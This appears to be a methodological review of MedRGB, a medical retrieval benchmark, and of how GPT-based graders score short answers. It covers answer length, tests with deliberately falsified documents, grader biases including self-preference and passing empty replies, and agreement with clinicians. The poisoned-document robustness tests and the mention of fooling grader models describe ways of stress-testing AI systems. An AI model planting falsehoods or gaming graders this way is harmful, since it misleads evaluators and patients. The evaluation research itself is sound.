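| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
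| BioASQ | GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 30.6 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| BioASQ | GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 26.3 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| BioASQ | Llama-3-70b | 24.9 | 29.6 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-3.5 | 28.4 | 33.0 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 25.6 | 29.6 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| PubMedQA | Llama-3-70b | 29.4 | 35.2 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 29.6 | 33.2 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 25.2 | 28.9 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
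| MedQA | Llama-3-70b | 27.3 | 32.6 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 21.7 | 25.7 | 79.0 | 80.3 |
| MMLU | Llama-3-70b | 23.6 | 28.8 | 80.0 | 81.0 |

Across all the mixtures, exact match ranges from 21 to 35 and the GPT-based score from 79 to 84. With five documents, 8 of the 60 GPT-based scores are below 80. With ten, 17 of 60 are, and the lowest is 75.9, for GPT-3.5 on BioASQ. These results contradict Ngo and colleagues' statement that the GPT-based score stays above 80% in all settings.

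The three models get similar GPT-based scores. With five documents, their scores never differ by more than 2.1 points on the same question set and mixture. With one relevant document, there is only one sub-question per main question, so a PubMedQA score is based on 500 sub-answers and has a margin of error of about three points. Most of the differences between models are therefore too small to interpret. Irrelevant documents also have little effect on the score.

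The task may be easy. A model has to find a fact in a true document and copy it, which takes little medical knowledge, so weak and strong models could do it about equally well. The missing 16 to 21 points would then come mostly from problems that affect all the models, such as ambiguous sub-questions or reference answers that leave out part of the right answer.

Another possibility is that the grader is too lenient for differences to show. It does reject some answers, since its scores are very low when all the documents are false. But GPT-4o wrote the false answers to contrast strongly with the true ones, so they are easy to reject. A grader could reject yogurt bacteria as the cause of a heart infection and still miss a slightly wrong dose.

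The models' raw outputs would help decide between these explanations. If all three models lose marks on the same sub-questions, the problem is probably in the questions or the answer key. If they make a similar number of mistakes but different ones, they may really be about equally good. Clinicians could then check whether the sub-answers with full marks deserve them.

Scores may be lower with ten documents simply because models sometimes skip sub-questions when there are many, and skipped sub-questions presumably count as wrong. GPT-3.5 had the largest drop in score.

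Exact match separates the models, but not very informatively. With five relevant documents, GPT-4o-mini comes last by exact match on all four question sets, yet it beats GPT-3.5 on all four by the GPT-based score. GPT-4o-mini may just be wordier.

Crude text comparison can still be useful for ranking whole systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which uses open-ended questions, text-overlap scores had correlations above 0.85 with human judgments of whole systems when the questions were about text. Graders consistently did better than overlap scores on individual answers, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. However, overlap scores give partial credit, unlike exact match, and many of the answers were names, which are harder to reword than a description of a disease.

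### The effect of answer length

GPT-4o wrote MedRGB's reference answers under a limit of four to five words. The integration test's prompt specifies a "concise" string from the document but no word limit, and the prompt's worked example has sub-answers of 12 and 9 words. A model that imitates the example will almost always fail exact match, even if its answers are accurate.

In the gymnast case, for example, the model's five sub-answers are 8 to 18 words long. Asked how obesity affects menstrual cycles, it copied a long clause about infertility, a shortened phase of the cycle and less frequent ovulation. If GPT-4o kept to its length limit, none of the five could match the key.

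The prompt in the robustness test limits sub-answers to four to five words, and the three sub-answers in its worked example have four words each. When all its documents are correct, this test is close to the integration test with all documents relevant, so comparing the two gives some idea of the limit's effect. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores with five documents.

| Question set | Exact match, no limit | Exact match, word limit | GPT-based, no limit | GPT-based, word limit |
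| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | 30.6 | 35.5 | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| PubMedQA | 33.0 | 46.1 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| MedQA | 33.2 | 38.4 | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| MMLU | 30.1 | 34.4 | 79.4 | 80.0 |

Exact match was higher in the robustness test for all three models on all four question sets, by 5.4 points on average, while changes in the GPT-based score ranged from −1.3 to +2.5 points. On PubMedQA, exact match rose by 13.1 points and the GPT-based score fell by 1.3. One would expect this pattern if the limit mainly changed the wording.

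The prompts differ in other ways too, so the limit may not account for the whole rise.

| Part of the prompt | Integration test | Robustness test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Some documents may be irrelevant | Some documents may contain factual errors |
| Matching documents to sub-questions | There may be more documents than sub-questions | Each document belongs to one sub-question |
| What the model writes before its sub-answer | The sub-question | The sub-question, the document's ID and an error flag |
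| If the model thinks the document is false | No instruction | Give the right fact instead |

Having to name the document first might help a model find the right passage. The error flag could make an exact match less likely, because the prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer from its own knowledge when it flagged a document, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of the correct PubMedQA documents. Ngo and colleagues also draw the documents at random, so the two tests may not use the same five documents for every question.

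The marks for answers that fail exact match are also consistent with an effect of length. Assuming the grader gave every exact match a full mark, GPT-3.5's other PubMedQA sub-answers averaged 0.74 marks without the length limit and 0.65 with it. The limit probably turned some correct but long answers into exact matches, so a larger share of the remaining answers were wrong.

*SanSi* (2026) has cleaner evidence, from a model that learned to write longer answers during training. Its average answer grew from 2.6 to 5.5 words and exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, but the share of answers a grader accepted barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. In another version of the training, 17.5% of the answers contained the reference answer plus extra words, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", and the grader accepted 95.6% of these.

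A tester can reduce the problem by telling the model how long the reference answer is. *L-Eval* (2023) does this for long documents, with instructions such as "We need a 50-word summary". It also found that scores from model graders were less sensitive to answer length than scores based on matching words.

MedRGB's exact-match scores are still only 27 to 46 with the word limit, so length isn't the only reason they are low. But exact-match scores can be much higher. When Sekharan and colleagues tested models on answerable questions from a later version of *SQuAD*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an exact match 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 85% of the time. Those questions have several reference answers, and the researchers had used a program to choose a prompt that scored well against them.

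### What a score of 80 can mean

A GPT-based score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the sub-answers are right, because half marks count towards it. All three of these results give a score of 80:

| Fully right | Half right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% |

If F is the percentage of fully right answers and H the percentage of half-right ones, the score is F + H/2. F can't be larger than the score, and since F and H add up to at most 100, F can't be smaller than twice the score minus 100. GPT-3.5 scored 82.6 on PubMedQA, so between 65.2% and 82.6% of its answers were fully right, assuming the grader made no mistakes.

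These limits also set a minimum on how much of the gap between the two scores comes from wording. GPT-4o-mini scored 21.0 by exact match and 80.4 by the GPT-based score, so the grader must have marked at least 60.8% of its sub-answers as fully right. This means that at least 39.8% of all its sub-answers received full marks but differed in wording from the key.

Partial marks can also change which model looks better. Sekharan and colleagues tested two models on 10,000 questions, about half of which had no answer in the passage. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7 by exact match, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2. A grader then gave marks between 0 and 1 to the answers that had failed exact match on answerable questions. With these marks included, Claude led by 92.8 to 91.7.

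The published distribution of marks shows that Claude's lead came from partly right answers, so the ranking depends on how much credit those answers get. If marks of at least 0.95 count as fully right and all others as wrong, Gemini leads again by 89.1 to 88.4. If marks from 0.20 to 0.94 instead earn half credit, roughly as in MedRGB, Claude leads by 91.1 to 90.8.

Half a mark may be fair for a list of symptoms, but it makes little sense for a dose, because the dose a patient takes is either right or wrong. Sekharan and colleagues are careful to call their graded results scores, not percentages of correct answers. MedRGB's results would be much easier to interpret if Ngo and colleagues also reported the shares of sub-answers that got 1, 0.5 and 0.

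### Scores when the documents are false

The robustness test keeps the reference answers from the original documents, so a model that copies the false fact from an altered document gets the sub-answer wrong. To earn marks, it has to supply the true fact from its own knowledge or find it in another document.

With five false documents, exact match was between 0.2 and 1.1 for every model and question set. The GPT-based scores were a little higher.

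| Question set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ | 4.5 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| PubMedQA | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| MedQA | 2.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| MMLU | 2.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

GPT-3.5 flagged the most false documents on all four question sets but had the lowest sub-answer score on each. GPT-4o-mini flagged fewer documents but supplied more of the true facts.

Doubling the number of false documents to ten raised the GPT-based score in all twelve cases. The largest rise was for GPT-4o-mini on BioASQ, from 9.1 to 14.0. The models flagged about the same share of documents as before, so they may have found some of the true facts in other documents. GPT-4o altered each document to falsify the answer to that document's sub-question, but the document could still contain a fact that answers another sub-question.

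Both scores rise almost linearly with p, the share of correct documents. The table shows this for GPT-3.5 on BioASQ with five documents. The last column is a weighted average of the GPT-based scores at p = 0 and p = 100.

| p | Exact match | GPT-based score | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.7 | 4.5 | |
| 20% | 8.2 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| 40% | 14.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| 60% | 23.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
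| 80% | 28.5 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| 100% | 35.5 | 79.7 | |

The weighted average is within 1.3 points of the reported GPT-based score for all 48 five-document mixtures. As with the detection rate, most of the rise comes from the tester supplying more correct documents. The close fit suggests that models treat each document more or less separately. Four correct documents do little to help a model restore the fact missing from a false one, probably because each sub-question was meant to concern a fact found in only one document.

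### A low score as a warning of misinformation

Ngo and colleagues suggest that a low GPT-based score might indicate misinformation in the retrieved documents, since the score stays around 80 when the documents are true. This works very well within MedRGB. GPT-3.5 scored 1.8 on PubMedQA with no correct documents and 81.3 with only correct ones. Its score of 50.5 on one of the mixtures gives an estimate that (50.5 − 1.8) / (81.3 − 1.8), or 61%, of the documents were correct, and the true share was 60%.

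The score depends on an answer key that GPT-4o took from the documents before falsifying them. A deployed system has only the documents its search returned, not an answer key. If it already had reliable answers to the sub-questions, it could give the model those answers and wouldn't need the documents.

Generating an answer key from the retrieved documents wouldn't help, because a factual error in a document would carry over into the reference answer, and a model that copied the error would get full marks.

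A grader can also work without an answer key, by checking whether the passage supports the answer. Sekharan and colleagues tried this on answerable questions, using answers that had failed exact match, and the grader accepted 95.3% of Claude's and 94.0% of Gemini's. This method can help find correct answers with unusual wording, but it can't detect a false passage. In the Parkinson's case, "Vitamin C infusions" would pass because the altered abstract supports it.

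The idea could still help check a document collection. A hospital could keep a few hundred sub-questions with clinician-verified answers and run them through its system every month. A sudden fall in the score would be a reason to look for bad documents, although a change to the search program or the model could also lower the score. The check would cover only the facts in the set. For a new question, a system needs some other comparison, such as the one Chen, Qian and colleagues make between a model's answer from the documents and its answer from its own knowledge.

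### What is missing about the grader

Ngo and colleagues don't say which GPT model or version did the grading. They print the full prompts for the other steps of the benchmark, but only a shortened one for scoring. They report no comparison of the GPT grader's marks with human ones, and they don't say how skipped sub-answers count.

The grader's prompt doesn't include the document, but this may not matter much. Ho and colleagues found that all three of their graders agreed better with people when they weren't given the source passage. This is probably because comparing two short answers is a simple task, and a long passage only distracts from it.

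The choice of grader matters more. Ho and colleagues had three graders mark the same model's answers on one dataset, and the model scored 57.9%, 65.6% or 80.5% depending on the grader. It scored 1.2% by exact match. Without knowing the name and version of MedRGB's grader, other researchers can't reproduce MedRGB's scores or safely compare a new model with the three that Ngo and colleagues tested.

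## How a GPT grader misjudges short answers

To mark a sub-answer, a GPT grader has to do three things:

1. Read the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer (the one it is marking).
2. Decide whether the candidate means the same as the reference answer.
3. Choose a level, which in MedRGB is 1, 0.5 or 0.

Each step can go wrong. Researchers found many of the known grading failures in long answers, such as essays and chatbot replies, and some don't occur with four-word answers.

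| Step | Failure | Does it affect four-word answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | The grader passes a reply with no content | Sometimes, with weaker graders |
| Reading | The grader favours longer or more fluent answers | Very little |
| Deciding | The grader trusts its own knowledge over the key | Probably yes |
| Deciding | The grader fails a right answer that the key leaves out | Yes |
| Deciding | The grader overlooks a small word that changes the meaning | Probably yes |
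| Deciding | The grader favours answers from its own model family | Probably very little |
| Choosing a level | The mark depends on the prompt's wording | Yes, especially half marks |
| All three | The mark changes between runs | Yes, but it mostly averages out |
| All three | A new model version marks differently | Yes |

### When the reference answer contradicts the grader's knowledge

A grader should compare the candidate answer with the reference answer, but it may also have its own answer from training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what graders do when their own answer conflicts with the reference. They took questions from four datasets on general knowledge and science and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. In one example, the reference answer for what Iceland is made up of was changed from "volcanoes" to "glaciers". The grader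 should mark against the reference it is given, so after the change it should accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes".

The researchers swapped answers in two main ways. For a random swap, they picked another answer of the same type from the same dataset, which could be absurd. For example, one swap replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make. The researchers kept only swapped answers that conflicted with the graders' own knowledge.

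GPT-4o then wrote a candidate for each of the two answers, in full sentences. Each question therefore has four pairings of key and candidate. Two of them match and should pass, and the other two should fail. Human annotators checked all the swaps and candidates by hand to make sure that these verdicts were right. The main measure is the difference between a grader's accuracy with each key:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

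A grader that always follows the key it is given has a gap of about zero. The thirteen graders were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for each pairing and includes a Qwen model that failed in a different way.

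| Key | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen-2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | Pass | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Original | Swapped | Fail | 97.6% | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Swapped | Original | Fail | 85.5% | 91.8% | 23.1% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Pass | 14.0% | 98.8% | 47.1% |

(GPT-4o's first two figures average about 97%, not the 98.5% that Lee and colleagues report elsewhere, but this makes little difference to the size of the drop.)

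GPT-4o scored 49.8% with the swapped key, no better than the 50% that a grader would score by failing every answer. It passed 14.0% of the answers that matched the swapped key and at most 14.5% of those that contradicted it, so the key had very little influence on its verdicts. Qwen-2.5-72B was often too lenient, passing up to 77% of the true answers even though the key contradicted them.

Plausible swaps reduced the grader's accuracy less. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and it marked 60.5% of the answers that matched the swapped answer key correct.

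Lee and colleagues conclude that using larger models doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this when comparing model sizes within a family, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Training a model to reason before it answers also seems to help. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points and its reasoning version lost 13.8, although a smaller reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, lost 40.0.

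The graders' own knowledge seems to cause the gap. When the researchers used a grader's own wrong answer as the swapped key, the gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The gap was also larger when the swapped answer was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which models probably know less firmly. Most textbook medicine changes slowly and appears often in training data, so the gap may be relatively large for medical keys.

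The grader's confidence in its own answer probably matters more than whether the key contradicts that answer. In the test with the grader's own answers, the original key also contradicted them, but accuracy was about the same with either key. The grader had got these questions wrong, so it may not have been very confident in its answers.

Changing the prompt helped only to a limited extent. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy gap on SciQ in percentage points.

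| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference answer | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning several times, then a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps but widened it for random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, and in all of them the grader had disregarded the reference answer. In the Mowgli case, its output stated that the reference answer was incorrect and should have been Shere Khan, then marked the candidate wrong for repeating the reference answer.

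### Which false-document tests this affects

This failure does little harm in MedRGB as long as the key is true, because an answer that copies a planted error contradicts both the key and any background knowledge the grader has. On SciQ, GPT-4o wrongly passed at most 2.4% of such answers. That rate is low, but so are MedRGB's scores when every document is false, and GPT-3.5's score of 1.8 on PubMedQA could consist entirely of grading errors. If the grader has no background knowledge of a fact, such as one patient's heart rhythm, it can only compare the answer with the key.

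The failure matters more when the key is outdated or mistaken. Doctors once advised parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy, and now they advise introducing peanuts early. Suppose the search step fetched an old abstract and GPT-4o took the reference answer from it. A model that copied the old advice would match the key, but a grader trained on the newer advice might give that answer 0. A grader whose training ended before a guideline changed may also mark a correct new answer wrong, even when it matches the key.

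The harm is greatest when the key is false on purpose. Some tests reward a model for reporting what its documents state, true or not. A researcher might also want to count how often a model repeats a planted error, by marking its sub-answers against the false answer. Suppose a model repeats the document's false claim on 90% of the questions and gives the true answer on the rest. With the error rates from SciQ, the two GPT graders would report roughly these shares:

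| Grader | Plausible false claims | Absurd false claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 14% |

With GPT-4o as the grader, a model that nearly always repeats absurd errors would appear to resist most of them. Lee and colleagues used full sentences as candidate answers, so the rates may differ for four-word answers, but the conflict doesn't depend on answer length.

### Right answers that the key leaves out

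A grader can also fail a correct answer because the answer key is incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind answers to general-knowledge questions. Among 624 answers, a grader given only the key wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the key was incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which uses legal questions, a grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Some of the answers it failed were correct but less specific than the key.

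Medical synonyms cause the same problem. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a GPT-5.4-mini grader that rejected a claim about acute rhinosinusitis because the source used terms such as "common cold" and "acute purulent rhinitis". Medical experts judged that the source supported the claim. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and reclassified 15 as correct. Strict grading may also explain some of the marks models lose in MedRGB even when their documents are true.

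Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, a method that gives the grader a short note of facts from Wikipedia. It accepts a candidate that matches the key and checks any other candidate against the note. The search for facts uses only the question, so the candidate can't influence it. On 384 new answers, FactForm's average error was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.112 for the best grader given only the key. That grader did better, however, on answers that the dataset's own key-based labels marked correct. Feng and colleagues also warn that a falsehood planted in a web page could end up in the note, which would be a serious weakness in a test that uses false documents.

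Lee and colleagues want a grader to follow the answer key even when the key is false, while Feng and colleagues want its marks to reflect the facts. Both aims are reasonable, but they suit different tests. MedRGB tests whether a model can restore a true fact, so a grader that departs from a mistaken key may give a fairer mark. In a test of whether a model follows its documents, departing from the key would invalidate the result.

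### Medical near-misses

One small word can change the meaning of a short medical answer. The table gives four invented examples and the mark that MedRGB's written rule seems to allow for each.

| What differs | Reference answer | Candidate | Mark under the rule | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose unit | 50 micrograms | 50 mg | 0.5 | The dose is a thousand times too high |
| Negation | not safe in pregnancy | safe in pregnancy | 0 | The advice is reversed |
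| Drug class against drug | amantadine | an antiviral | 0.5 | Ribavirin is an antiviral too |
| Acute against chronic | acute pancreatitis | chronic pancreatitis | 0.5 | The two need different care |

As with the tenfold overdose of amoxicillin, three of these candidates could earn half a mark from a grader that makes no mistakes. The rule is clear for the negation, but the grader has to give one missing word more weight than three matching ones. A candidate that names two drugs, such as "amantadine or levodopa", could also earn half a mark for hedging.

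Rules from general-knowledge tests don't transfer safely to medicine either. Lee and colleagues used the standard prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Under this prompt, the grader should accept "1.75" for a person's height when the key has "1.73 m", because the question already names the unit. Filling in a missing unit is harmless for a height, but for a dose it could hide a dangerous mistake.

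In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files. Six open-weight models then judged the records. Given the full record, they caught on average 93% of tenfold dose errors, 99% of swapped units and 95% of wrong codes for tests, drugs or referrals. They caught only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the patient's file.

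This last task is the closest to marking a sub-answer, since the model has to compare a stated value with the right one. It is harder because the right value is in a long record instead of a four-word key. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses despite being tuned for medicine, while the other five models missed none.

Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from cases where a model had wrongly called a record safe. In nine of them, the model had identified the contradiction between the value and the patient's file but still called the record safe. A grader that made the same mistake would compare correctly but choose the wrong level. The experiment didn't cover negation, drug classes, or the difference between acute and chronic disease. Testers could test a grader on these by changing one word in each of a few hundred correct sub-answers and counting how many it still passes.

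### Model family, style and length

Graders often favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models placed it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places. The doctors' review is still incomplete, so the study doesn't show which model's rankings were closest to clinical opinion.

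The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight families and found that each supported its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other families did. Much of this effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the grader, which suggests that graders favour a familiar style. But in *Play Favorites* (2025), Llama and Mistral graders didn't favour their own families, although GPT and Claude graders did. In Ghafouri's experiment, an apparent preference disappeared after allowing for the type of error.

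A four-word answer has little style for a GPT grader to favour, and the reference answer limits what the grader can reasonably accept. MedRGB's published scores allow a rough check for favouritism, since its grader and two of its three tested models are GPT models. With five relevant documents, Llama-3-70b had the highest GPT-based score on three of the four question sets. These scores show no obvious favouritism towards GPT models, although an unbiased grader might have given Llama a bigger lead.

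Length is also mainly a problem with long answers. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, after accounting for which model wrote them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference grew with length on HealthBench, a test of health answers. In MedRGB, the GPT-based scores were about the same with and without a word limit.

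Some graders pass replies that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted about 10% of such replies on general questions, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted under 1%. A program can assign a score of 0 to blank sub-answers before they reach the grader.

### The wording of the prompt

A grader's marks can change when the same instructions are worded differently. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 graders on 880 items and compared each grader's agreement with itself when the instructions were reworded and when they stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of computer-science exams, changing the persona in the prompt turned one model from a harsh grader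 into a generous one.

MedRGB's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 form an ordered scale, and 0.5 is probably the least reliable of them. When Feng and colleagues ran earlier versions of their grader twice on short answers, "cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "partial" changed most often, while verdicts of right or wrong were far more stable. Without the full grading prompt from Ngo and colleagues, other researchers can't test how much its exact wording matters.

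### Repeated runs and new versions

A grader can mark the same answer differently on different days. Testers usually try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) did both and ran four graders ten times on the same long answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still changed, depending on the grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 13.3% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at zero.

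These changes affect a single answer much more than an average. MedRGB has 2,500 PubMedQA sub-answers when each question comes with five documents. If 3% of the marks flipped at random between two runs, the score would typically move by about a third of a percentage point. Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, such as marking every synonym for a disease wrong.

A new model version can cause a much larger shift. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review research papers under several prompts. Acceptance rates differed by 43 to 79 percentage points between versions of the same model line, while changing the prompt moved any one model's rate by at most 25 points. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the grader began giving 93% of research proposals the same score when it was updated from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2.

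Reviewing a paper involves far more opinion than comparing four words with a key, so shifts in strictness across model versions should usually be smaller in MedRGB. But the results with swapped keys show that GPT-4o and GPT-5, two models from one company, can mark short facts very differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which found these shifts, also notes that the name of a hosted model can come to refer to a different model, so the grader can change without the tester's knowledge.

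Feng and colleagues guarded against this by recording the system identifier returned with each response. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a statistical method for telling whether the tested system or the grader has changed. A simpler precaution is to keep a few hundred old sub-answers and regrade them before each new test.

### Exact match also makes mistakes

Exact match avoids most of these problems, but it fails many right answers. In a pilot study by Feng and colleagues, it failed 48 of 115 right answers (42%) and passed none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which passed any answer containing the reference answer, failed 19 of the right answers but passed two of the wrong ones. On the later set of 384 answers, exact match had an average error of 0.416, nearly four times that of the best grader given only the answer key.

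Errors that are all in the same direction can still lead to bad decisions. In the pilot, the researchers used exact match to choose how a system should adjust its confidence in its answers. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the resulting system gave 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 than one that used the original confidence, and withheld only 7.8 more wrong ones.

Model graders do very well on some simple tasks. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of the answers checked, depending on the type of question. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), one of 30 hand-checked verdicts was wrong because the grader used its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. Neither result shows how well a grader would agree with clinicians on medical answers.

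A tester can also use the grader only for answers that fail exact match, as Sekharan and colleagues did and as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) does for its search tasks. For short answers, this would prevent some of the errors that Lee and colleagues found, because an answer identical to the key would pass without going to the grader. A wrong dose that the grader accepts would still pass.

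A program that checks specific facts could help check doses. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught every tenfold dose error but only 30% of the swapped units, while a majority vote of the six models caught every error of both types. Across all error types, the checker caught 71%, the majority vote 87%, and the two together 97%.

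## How far model graders agree with clinicians

Ngo and colleagues didn't compare their GPT grader's marks with clinicians' marks, so the evidence has to come from studies of model graders on other medical tasks. Many such studies have been published in the past two years, and they report agreement ranging from near-perfect to little better than chance. The results vary partly because the tasks differ and partly because the studies measured agreement in different ways.

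### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the clinician give the same verdict. When most sub-answers are right, a grader that accepts nearly everything will score high on this measure even if it misses most of the errors.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader accepts | 88 | 9 | 97 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
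| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 89 of the 100. But the grader passed nine of the ten wrong answers, so it's almost useless for finding mistakes. Cohen's kappa exposes this by allowing for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the grader accepted 97% of answers and the clinician 90%, both at random, they would both accept 87.3% and both reject 0.3%, for a chance agreement of 87.6%. The observed agreement was 89%, so kappa is (0.890 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the grader and the clinician had each accepted half of the answers, the same 89% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.78.

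Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, which is awkward for marks of 0, 0.5 and 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a half-mark gap counts a quarter as much as a full-mark gap. It seems a natural choice for MedRGB, but if the grader gave half a mark to an answer with a tenfold overdose and the clinician gave it 0, weighted kappa would count one of the grader's worst mistakes as a small disagreement.

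### When clinicians disagree with each other

Clinicians make mistakes too, which limits how well any grader can agree with them. Suppose two clinicians each judge 90% of sub-answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 82% of sub-answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A grader that never made a mistake would agree with either clinician on only 90%, and the disagreements would look like the grader's errors.

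Researchers therefore often compare a grader's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. This is fairer than expecting 100%, but it can mislead when the grader is compared with a panel's joint verdict. If the two clinicians resolved every disagreement correctly, their joint verdict would be wrong only on the 1% of answers that both had misjudged. A grader that was right 85% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of theirs, would agree with the joint verdict on about 84% of answers. That is higher than the clinicians' 82% agreement with each other, even though each clinician alone is more accurate than the grader.

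On some tasks clinicians disagree because there is no single right answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two large benchmarks where model graders agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. On one of them, MedHELM, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 between a panel of model graders and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves (1 would mean identical scores). Both figures are low enough that neither group's scores are a firm standard.

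### What the reviews of healthcare graders found

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used a model grader on a healthcare task. It records whether each study checked its grader against experts but doesn't report how many did. Its agreement figures come from much smaller groups of studies.

| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
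| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(The paper's discussion gives a kappa range that goes up to 0.93.) At most 36 of the 134 studies contributed to this table, and fewer if any study appears in more than one row. Researchers may also be more likely to publish an agreement figure when it is high, so the medians could overstate agreement for graders in general.

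Of the 49 studies in the smaller review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 13 involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. None tested whether the grader's marks stayed stable over time.

The lowest percent agreement with experts in the larger review was 66%, when GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a proposed medical term was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. Marking sub-answers is a similar task, because a grader faces the same decision when the key has "amantadine" and the answer is "an antiviral". The highest agreement was 96%, when a group of four models scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

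One grader in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first measure is very lenient, and readers can learn little about a grader from it alone. If experts split over a yes-or-no question, any verdict agrees with at least one of them, so the grader gets credit on the items where the right verdict is hardest to know.

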